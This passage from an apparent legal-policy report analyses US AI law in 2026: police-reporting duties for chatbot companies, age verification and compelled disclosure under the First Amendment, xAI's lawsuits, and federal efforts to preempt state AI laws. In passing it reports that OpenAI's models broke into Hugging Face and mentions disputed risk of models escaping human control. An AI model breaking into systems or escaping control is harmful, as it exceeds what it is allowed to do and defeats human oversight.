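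That is an advantage over the current lawsuits. Courts still disagree about whether chatbots are products, services or media, and expert evidence about how a model produced a particular answer can be hard to interpret. In negligence cases, courts are much more used to deciding what employees knew and did.

Lior also argues that the duty would fit AI companies better than therapists, because therapists owe strict confidentiality to their patients and AI companies don't. This argument is less convincing. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, companies do have a legal duty of confidentiality, with limited exceptions. If it doesn't, weak legal protection is still a poor reason to disclose more, because people may tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist without knowing that the law treats the two conversations differently.

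Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, opposes compulsory reporting mainly because AI companies lack context. Threat assessors consider a person's intentions, psychiatric and criminal history, and access to weapons, while a company usually has only the text of the conversation. Diab doubts that the main failure in the Tumbler Ridge case was OpenAI's. Police had made several mental health calls to Van Rootselaar's home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner later recovered them.

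But this evidence also supports sharing information. The police hadn't seen her chats, but they already knew about the hospital stays and the guns, so they might have read the chats very differently from an OpenAI moderator who knew about neither. Nobody can show that a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later, but Diab's argument doesn't show that it would have been useless.

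Diab's objection about workload is stronger. He expects police forces already struggling with digital evidence to receive large numbers of ambiguous referrals. A company that fails to report a future murderer risks a lawsuit and terrible publicity, while the burden of an unnecessary report falls mostly on the police and the wrongly accused user. Immunity for good-faith reports would protect companies that make honest mistakes, but it would also give them more reason to report. Users who learned about the referrals might also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including thoughts they would never act on.

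An expert agency could take some work off the police by screening companies' reports, as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Diab points out that such an agency would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still have only fragments to work from. The agency could combine reports from several companies, which might help when someone moves to another chatbot after a ban, but the government would then hold files on people who have committed no crime.

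Lior acknowledges that the narrow trigger gives companies a reason to have fewer people review fewer conversations, because the duty begins when a human reviews a flagged one. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness, but to do so a court would have to hold that the company should have looked. If the government tells companies to look for evidence of crimes, the Fourth Amendment problem returns.

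The New York University framework would avoid part of this problem. It would make companies maintain, publish and follow a policy on how they escalate violent threats, without giving them a general duty to monitor. A company that promised human reviewers in its policy couldn't quietly drop them. The approach resembles SB 53's rules for safety frameworks and has the same weakness, which is that a company could promise very little.

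A narrow duty also might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. The case meets Lior's condition, since software flagged the posts and employees reviewed them. But OpenAI's staff found no credible and imminent threat, so a law limited to such threats would have let the company make the same decision. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting may not resolve cases like this one. A duty wide enough to cover the Tumbler Ridge case would have to include people who write disturbing things months before they act, and the far larger number who write them but never act.

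A narrow duty would fit the Florida State case better, if the questions there were as specific as Uthmeier describes. The main difficulty would then be time, because Ikner allegedly asked some of them only minutes before the shooting. The 72-hour reporting deadline that New York and Illinois set for frontier developers would have been far too long. A law meant for such cases would need to require companies to keep trained reviewers available at all hours, with a police contact who could respond immediately.

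As a less intrusive first step than compulsory reports, states could require companies to publish their thresholds for referring users to the police, the number of users they refer, and, where the police provide feedback, how many of those referrals involved a real danger. Diab prefers voluntary agreements between governments and companies, but OpenAI made its promises to Canada only after eight people had died. Published counts would let outsiders check whether such promises had changed anything. Without them, legislators can't tell whether a duty to report would produce something like the 22% in the invented example or the 1.8%.

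## Age checks and compelled reports: what the First Amendment allows

A law that made AI companies publish their police referrals would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts read it as protecting people who want to see lawful material, and websites and trade groups rely on that protection to challenge laws that make them check users' ages. Courts also read it as protecting companies from having to say what the state wants, which is the protection social media and AI companies use to challenge laws that make them report on themselves.

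The outcome often depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The state doesn't have to prove that no less restrictive law would work, so it wins much more often. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. They apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech only incidentally, and to most limits on advertising.

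### Pornography sites and the *Paxton* decision

Age checks are monitoring mandates because a site has to learn something about every visitor, adults included, to keep minors out. Louisiana was the first state to require them for pornography sites, starting in 2023, according to *Louisiana* (2026), a page on ungovr, a website that tracks technology laws. Republican-led legislatures in other states soon copied the law, though John Bel Edwards, the Louisiana governor who signed it, was a Democrat. In June 2025, the Supreme Court counted at least 22 states with similar laws, and by the end of that year about half the states had one. California still has none, according to ungovr.

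Texas's version, HB 1181, covers commercial websites where more than a third of the content is "sexual material harmful to minors", as Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains. The term means explicit material that counts as obscene under a test adjusted for minors, though adults have a right to see much of it. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or with records such as mortgage or employment records. A site that doesn't check can be fined up to $10,000 a day per violation, according to Easley's *Screening Speech* (2026).

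The adult industry's trade association sued, and earlier Supreme Court decisions supported its case. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court had ruled against federal laws meant to keep online pornography from minors. At that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, age verification didn't appear to be the least restrictive way to protect minors, since parents could install filtering software instead.

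In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld HB 1181 by 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them. He held that this power includes ordinary ways of enforcing an age limit, such as asking for proof of age. Because adults can still see everything after proving their age, he considered the burden on them incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny, which the law easily passed. According to SCOTUSblog, Thomas added that the law requires only methods "already in use by pornographic sites and other industries".

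Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that HB 1181 places a content-based burden on speech that is lawful for adults, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. She left open whether Texas could have met that test. Her reading of the earlier cases is stronger than the majority's. Showing a driver's license to a shop clerk also differs from uploading one to a pornography site, which could leak it.

FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that the Court limited its ruling in *Paxton* to cases in which "the State seeks only to verify age", and argues that the ruling should apply only to speech that states may lawfully keep from minors. News, religion and most conversation fall outside that category. In December 2025, six months after *Paxton*, a federal court permanently blocked Louisiana's age-check law for social media. The age-estimation rules in some states' chatbot laws could face the same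 objection, since most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

Courts haven't settled how much further a state can go. In July 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, partly upheld a block on a Texas law that makes companies filter content for minors. The full court has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. California went further in September with AB 1709, which Liu and Alajaji (2026), in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, call a functional ban on social media for people under 16. California's law shows that online age limits are no longer only a Republican cause or only about pornography, but a law that keeps teenagers away from lawful speech will be harder to defend than HB 1181.

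Even an age check for pornography can fail for reasons unrelated to speech. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a new Utah law aimed at companies that let people get around the state's age checks, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. People often get around the checks with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. A site that can't tell who is in Utah might have to check visitors everywhere. *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the judge objected on interstate commerce grounds. The case is now on hold because the legislature may change the law, according to *Pornhub's lawsuit against Utah is on hold* (Winslow, 2026).

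### App stores in Texas, phones in California

In 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws moving the age check from individual sites to the app store, and Alabama followed in 2026. The store must verify each account holder's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. It must also send the app's developer an "age signal" with the user's age range and consent status. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) notes that these laws cover nearly every app available to the public, including calculators and Bible apps as well as chatbots.

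California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, makes the provider of a device's operating system, such as Apple or Google, responsible for collecting users' ages. When a parent sets up a child's phone or computer, the system asks for the child's birth date or age, according to *AB 1856* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the act. The system then passes only an age bracket to app developers: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

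| | Utah | Texas | Louisiana | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the age check | App store | App store | App store | Operating system provider |
| Proof of age | Store must verify an age category | "Commercially reasonable" verification | Commercially available methods designed to be accurate | A stated age or birth date |
| Parental consent for downloads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What app developers receive | Age range and consent status | Age range and consent status | Age range and consent status | Age range |
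| Who can sue | Private individuals only | Attorney general, and private individuals under consumer law | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Main duties start | May 6, 2027 | In force since May 28, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Position in court | Challenge withdrawn in April 2026 | In force during the appeal | No reported ruling | No reported ruling |

Suppose Maya, who is 14, wants to download a news app. In Texas, the app store must already have verified her age, and it needs her mother's approval before the download. If the developer later adds in-app purchases, her mother has to approve again. In California, her mother enters Maya's birth date once, when setting up the phone, and Maya can then download the app without asking. Adults opening a new account also have to prove their age in Texas, but only have to state it in California.

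California's AB 1043 collects much less sensitive information but also verifies much less. The committee concedes that asking people for a birth date provides "no real verification", and the law depends on an adult entering the child's age truthfully. A 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can claim to be 18. The act matters mainly because a developer that receives an age signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range, so it cannot plead ignorance under other child-protection laws. The developer must rely on the signal unless it has its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong. Penalties reach $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, so negligent violations affecting 1,000 children could cost a developer up to $2.5 million.

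Before Governor Newsom signed AB 1856 on September 10, 2026, legislators removed a provision that would have extended the system to websites, and they exempted open-source operating systems. The EFF, a digital rights group, then withdrew its opposition to the amending bill, though it still considers AB 1043 a threat to anonymity and privacy. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* reports that large technology companies supported the original act. Their support may help explain why the act has attracted less litigation than Texas's law. The act also doesn't block anyone from downloading anything, so it burdens users' access to speech much less than Texas's law does.

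### The fight over Texas's app-store law

Texas's app store age verification law, SB 2420, was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. A few days earlier, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it, comparing it to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get parents' consent for each book a child bought (*Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*). He applied strict scrutiny.

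The Fifth Circuit let the law take effect in May and gave its reasons a week later. According to its opinion in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), SB 2420 regulates commercial speech at most, because an app listing proposes a transaction. The court applied this reasoning to free apps too, since users provide their data in exchange. The state therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its goal of helping parents protect children's privacy and safety. The court also criticized Pitman for blocking the whole law for everyone instead of protecting only the companies and students who had sued.

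Only two of the three judges endorsed this reasoning; the third agreed only with letting the law take effect. On July 6, Justice Samuel Alito issued one-sentence orders refusing to block the law, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). These rulings do not finally decide whether SB 2420 is constitutional.

The commercial-speech argument is weaker than the court suggests. Commercial speech mostly means advertising, and SB 2420 controls access to the app itself, which may be a newspaper. App stores propose transactions, but so do bookstores, and that doesn't make the books commercial speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and doubted that states could make children get a parent's permission before receiving protected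 speech. Texas has a better argument based on the apps' terms of service. A child who downloads an app may agree to share her location or give up her right to sue, and states have long restricted contracts with minors. But that argument better supports requiring parental consent to the contract than requiring it for every download.

Utah avoided a ruling by changing who enforces its law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sued the attorney general in February 2026, and the legislature then removed the attorney general's power to enforce the law. Loeb & Loeb notes that it can now be enforced only through private lawsuits. With no official left to sue, the trade group dropped its case, and companies may have to wait to be sued before they can test the law, according to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*. Until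 then, they will have to comply starting in May 2027 or risk damages.

Louisiana delayed its app store law for a year but kept most of it, as Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* explains. The state's attorney general will enforce the law, so opponents can still challenge it in court before it takes effect. They would start at a disadvantage because Louisiana is also in the Fifth Circuit.

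### When a state can make a company speak

HB 1181 originally required pornography sites to check ages and display health warnings, including one that pornography harms brain development. The Fifth Circuit upheld the age checks but rejected the warnings as compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

States can still require many disclosures, such as ingredient lists. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest,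 such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. This test is easier for states to meet than intermediate scrutiny.

The rule doesn't cover every true statement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected a California law that made certain anti-abortion pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notices were accurate, but they described services the centers didn't provide, and abortion is a highly divisive subject.

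Another California law, AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. In the reports, companies had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, describe how they moderated each category, and count the posts they had flagged and acted on. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued, but a district judge applied the *Zauderer* rule and let the law stand.

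In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the parts of the report dealing with these categories were probably unconstitutional. The court didn't consider these parts commercial speech because they proposed no transaction. They also went beyond facts about a product, since a company that has to explain whether a post about immigration counts as "hate speech" is taking a position on a political dispute. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less intrusive options, such as asking whether a company moderated certain categories without making the company define them.

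The state settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the provisions on these categories and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees. Companies must still post their terms of service and send them to the state.

New York had meanwhile passed its own version, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, with similar categories and penalties of up to $15,000 a day per violation. X sued in June 2025, relying heavily on its win in California. It also argued that the bill's sponsors wanted to influence what the site allowed, citing a letter in which they had criticized the moderation record of X and its owner, Elon Musk. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't bind courts in New York, but the state will have to explain why its nearly identical questions are less political than California's.

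New York's best reply is that users deserve to know how a platform they depend on handles abuse, and that the law lets each company choose its own rules. This has some appeal, since the state doesn't order anyone to remove posts. But a company may well feel pressure to moderate differently if it must report its record on "misinformation" to a prosecutor twice a year.

### xAI and the contents of training data

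Musk's AI company has been less successful against California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

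xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation. The last claim is separate from the First Amendment and may be more dangerous to the state. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette companies disclose the ingredients of each brand, because publication would have destroyed the value of secret recipes.

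California can answer that a high-level summary reveals much less than a recipe. Knowing that a developer used public web pages and licensed news articles wouldn't let a competitor copy its model. xAI has a stronger case over smaller details, such as an unusual dataset its rivals haven't thought of using. The law looks fairly safe under the First Amendment because it requires companies to disclose facts about their own products, not to give an opinion on whether they should have used the data.

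On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training data disclosure law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The ruling didn't establish that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Bernal's decision is the latest reported ruling. CAIDP, an advocacy group on California's side, expected the appeals court to decide by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

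*xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California. It argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems and that disclosure laws help users make informed choices. Free-speech groups often distrust compelled disclosure, so this support suggests that the line between facts and opinions matters to people besides the state's lawyers.

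### Which AI reports are safest

The cases suggest a rough order for AI reporting duties. This table runs from the safest to the most exposed, and the last row describes a law that a state might pass, not an existing one:

| Duty | Best argument for the state | Best argument for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Count crisis referrals | It is a number about the company's own service | Readers may mistake a high count for proof of danger |
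| Report a safety incident | The report describes an event, and officials need it to protect people | Deciding what qualifies can require a judgment about risk |
| Summarize training data | The facts concern the company's own product | Details may reveal trade secrets |
| Publish a safety framework | The company chooses its own commitments and wording | It must give opinions about dangers that may never occur |
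| Describe the risk of algorithmic discrimination | Civil rights law already applies to the product | It must adopt the state's disputed idea of discrimination |
| Explain how a chatbot treats "misinformation" or "hate speech" | Users want to know what the chatbot will refuse to discuss | The duty is almost the same as the one in AB 587 |

Incident-reporting requirements are among the more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge because governments have long required companies to report workplace injuries, chemical spills and defective cars. If courts treated every such requirement as suspect, much ordinary regulation would fall. Confidentiality also helps, since the company doesn't have to criticize itself in public, but it doesn't guarantee that a law will survive. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether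 their services could expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, but the court still applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

*NetChoice* is the best precedent for a developer that wants to challenge the requirement to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries under laws such as SB 53. As in *NetChoice*, the state is requiring a company to predict harm. A developer could argue that scientists dispute whether its model might escape human control, and that a state can't make the company take a side.

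The comparison has limits, because the children's law required companies to judge which lawful speech was harmful and then reduce the risk, which came close to making them censor it. SB 53 mainly covers physical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and how the company tests for them. A company that thinks the risk is negligible may say so in its framework. Courts could still object to particular questions, but the frameworks as a whole look more like a chemical plant's safety data than the reports AB 587 required. They would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if a state added political bias or misinformation to the risks companies must address.

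Legislators can reduce the danger by asking companies for events, numbers and existing policies, and by letting them use their own categories. A requirement to report how many users a company referred to the police would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a requirement to explain which of its users' political views it considered extremist probably wouldn't.

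## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have looked for ways to override many state AI laws at once, whereas First Amendment challenges target individual provisions. As of early December 2026, they haven't succeeded. Congress has passed no general preemption statute, and its three leading AI bills would all leave stronger state laws in force.

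### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace those laws. A budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass it by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But its provisions have to concern the federal budget, so Senate Republicans changed the moratorium to apply only to states that wanted broadband money.

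Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the moratorium would override protections for children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, quickly withdrew her support for it, and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on July 1, 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

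That November, Trump asked Congress to put a national AI standard into the annual defense bill, which passes nearly every year. House Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December because they lacked the votes. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, treaties, and laws made under the Constitution superior to state law. An agency's regulation can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. A president's policy alone cannot. An executive order directs how federal officials use their existing powers but does not give them new ones.

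The Supreme Court applied this principle to a presidential memorandum in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused because its own rules barred another appeal. The Court sided with Texas, even though the president was trying to honor a treaty obligation. Trump's AI order has less legal support than Bush's memorandum, since no treaty or statute calls for a national AI policy.

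Alan Butler, head of the privacy organization EPIC, made the same objection within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to sue, identify the laws the administration dislikes, restrict grants, and look for grounds for preemption in the statutes they already administer.

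### What became of the order's tools

The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department has since taken part in at least two cases. It joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026. In August, the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest lets the government give its views without becoming a party.

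Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) found no indication that the White House had gone to court over a state AI law. That overlooks the Colorado intervention, but the department seems not to have started any case of its own, including over the three frontier laws, as far as public reports show. The Minnesota filing is harder to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers and children, since a ban on software that undresses people in photographs comes close to that description.

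The Justice Department formed another AI task force in November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement against people who misuse AI. This task force appears to be separate from the one that challenges state laws.

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of burdensome state laws within 90 days, by March 2026, but no published list seems to exist. This matters because two of the order's other tools depend on the list.

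One of those tools is federal broadband funding. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Non-deployment funds are the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. As of June, the Associated Press had seen no sign that the administration had withheld any of this money, and there have been no later reports that it has.

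Withholding the money would also invite a lawsuit. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress deny some highway money to states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition related to road safety. Congress had written that condition into a statute, whereas the BEAD statute doesn't mention state AI laws. The link between rural broadband and AI safety reports is also much weaker than the link between alcohol and car crashes.

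The other tool that depended on the list was a request to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcast and some internet services. The order told the commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would override state ones. The commission has not adopted one. It would first have to show that its power over communications extends to the development of AI models, and Congress has never said that it does.

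On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Broadband Breakfast quotes the proposal as treating a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The argument relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool that predicts how well applicants will sell insurance, and adjusts the scores to satisfy a state's discrimination law. On this view, the vendor is deceiving employers about its predictions, so the state law requires conduct that federal law prohibits.

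The theory is weak because the vendor could tell employers about the adjustment and obey both laws. Even a final policy statement would only express the agency's opinion, which courts need not accept. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that federal drug labeling rules preempted certain lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court disagreed and let a patient who had lost her arm keep her award. The FTC also chose an odd target. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act by July.

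The administration's clearest success against a state AI bill was probably in Utah, where a White House letter, rather than any of these tools, helped stop a Republican's proposal. Democratic states have been much harder to intimidate. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's frontier bill, told the Associated Press. Connecticut's Governor Ned Lamont, who had opposed a broad AI bill in 2024, signed one in 2026 despite an industry request for a veto.

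### The Commerce Clause argument after *Ross*

Without a federal statute that overrides state AI laws, opponents need a constitutional argument, and the broadest is based on the dormant Commerce Clause. If courts accepted it, they could strike down both frontier AI laws and chatbot laws, whatever those laws said about speech or discrimination.

The argument comes in two versions. The first is that a state may not control business conduct outside its borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made beer companies promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. Under that law, a brewer couldn't set a price in Massachusetts without considering the effect in Connecticut. Critics see the same problem in state AI laws. Because a company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, they argue, California's rules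 for testing the model also determine what people in Ohio can use.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers relied on *Healy* and similar cases to argue for a rule that would invalidate nearly any state law whose practical effect was to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases concerned states that had tried to give their own businesses or consumers an advantage over those of other states. The proposed rule would have threatened many ordinary laws that affect people elsewhere.

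The second version is the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this too, but only by 5–4, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought the producers hadn't alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but she said judges couldn't weigh a farmer's costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Six justices still accepted that courts could do this balancing in a suitable case.

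*Ross* ended the first version and left the second available but hard to win. An AI company might do a little better than the pork producers did, because a developer can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state, whereas a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas. Judges may also find it easier to compare money with safety than with morality, which would answer Barrett's objection.

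That comparison would probably favor the states, though. The three frontier laws place fairly small burdens on very large companies and could prevent mass deaths. A state that could order a model shut down nationwide would be in a weaker position, since it would impose much larger burdens on people who can't vote there. The September ruling against part of Utah's age-verification law shows that judges still take the Commerce Clause seriously.

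Congress doesn't face this difficulty, because its power over interstate commerce covers AI development, and a valid federal law would settle the matter whatever courts thought of the balance. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order states not to pass laws, and that a preemption clause has to regulate private parties. A moratorium with no federal standard would be open to that objection. Its defenders could answer that it gives companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 does.

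### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for laws on child protection, intellectual property and free speech. Over the next eight months, the main House proposal came to differ greatly from the framework in its approach to state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would have blocked state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this language could displace all three frontier laws. California's law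 on training data was also at risk.

Critics objected to the draft for different reasons. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

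Obernolte and Trahan responded by narrowing the bill. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors, would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this restriction. States would have kept their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, according to a later release from Rep. Trahan's office.

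In exchange, the July bill offered federal rules that went beyond the state laws. It based its higher tiers largely on spending. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development costs over three years would have needed an annual audit, so a startup with an enormous model and few customers couldn't have escaped the higher tiers as it can in California. The largest companies would also have had to hire a licensed outside verifier. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could have suspended it for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a final one. Defying a suspension could have cost $10 million per violation per day.

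That bill never left committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a House committee had reached the floor. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and opposition to weakening state laws had grown. ARI (2026) joined groups ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies in asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards that would let states pass stricter laws.

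On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals from the following weeks: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

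| Proposal | What it would add federally | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No AI safety rules | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A framework for frontier AI, among many other subjects | Three-year block on regulating AI development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, incident reports, emergency suspensions | Displaces state rules on the same three subjects | In committee |
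| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Outside verification, but no binding safety standards | Stronger laws survive | Summary only |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Stronger laws survive | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, developer liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

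A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws, so somebody has to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the final FRONTIER Act requires companies to report any theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. California allows 15 days and requires a report only if someone is killed or injured, so its rule is weaker on both counts and the federal rule would override it. Now suppose another state requires a report within 24 hours, but only after an injury. That rule is faster than the federal one but covers fewer thefts, so neither is clearly stronger.

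A court could compare the two laws as a whole, in which case only one would apply. It could also compare them provision by provision, and the company would then have 24 hours to report thefts that caused an injury and 72 hours to report other thefts. The second reading protects the public better but keeps much of the variation that companies complain about. Trahan hasn't released the full text, so it isn't yet clear which reading it would support.

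### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Until then, Republicans could try to attach preemption to a year-end bill. Any pending bill, including the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, expires if it hasn't passed by January 3, when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The new majorities make a broad moratorium very unlikely, but they don't guarantee a federal floor. Most bills will need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, which would take two-thirds of each chamber to override. Not all Democrats oppose preemption. Trahan, for example, helped write the June draft. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, although a federal standard has become more plausible.

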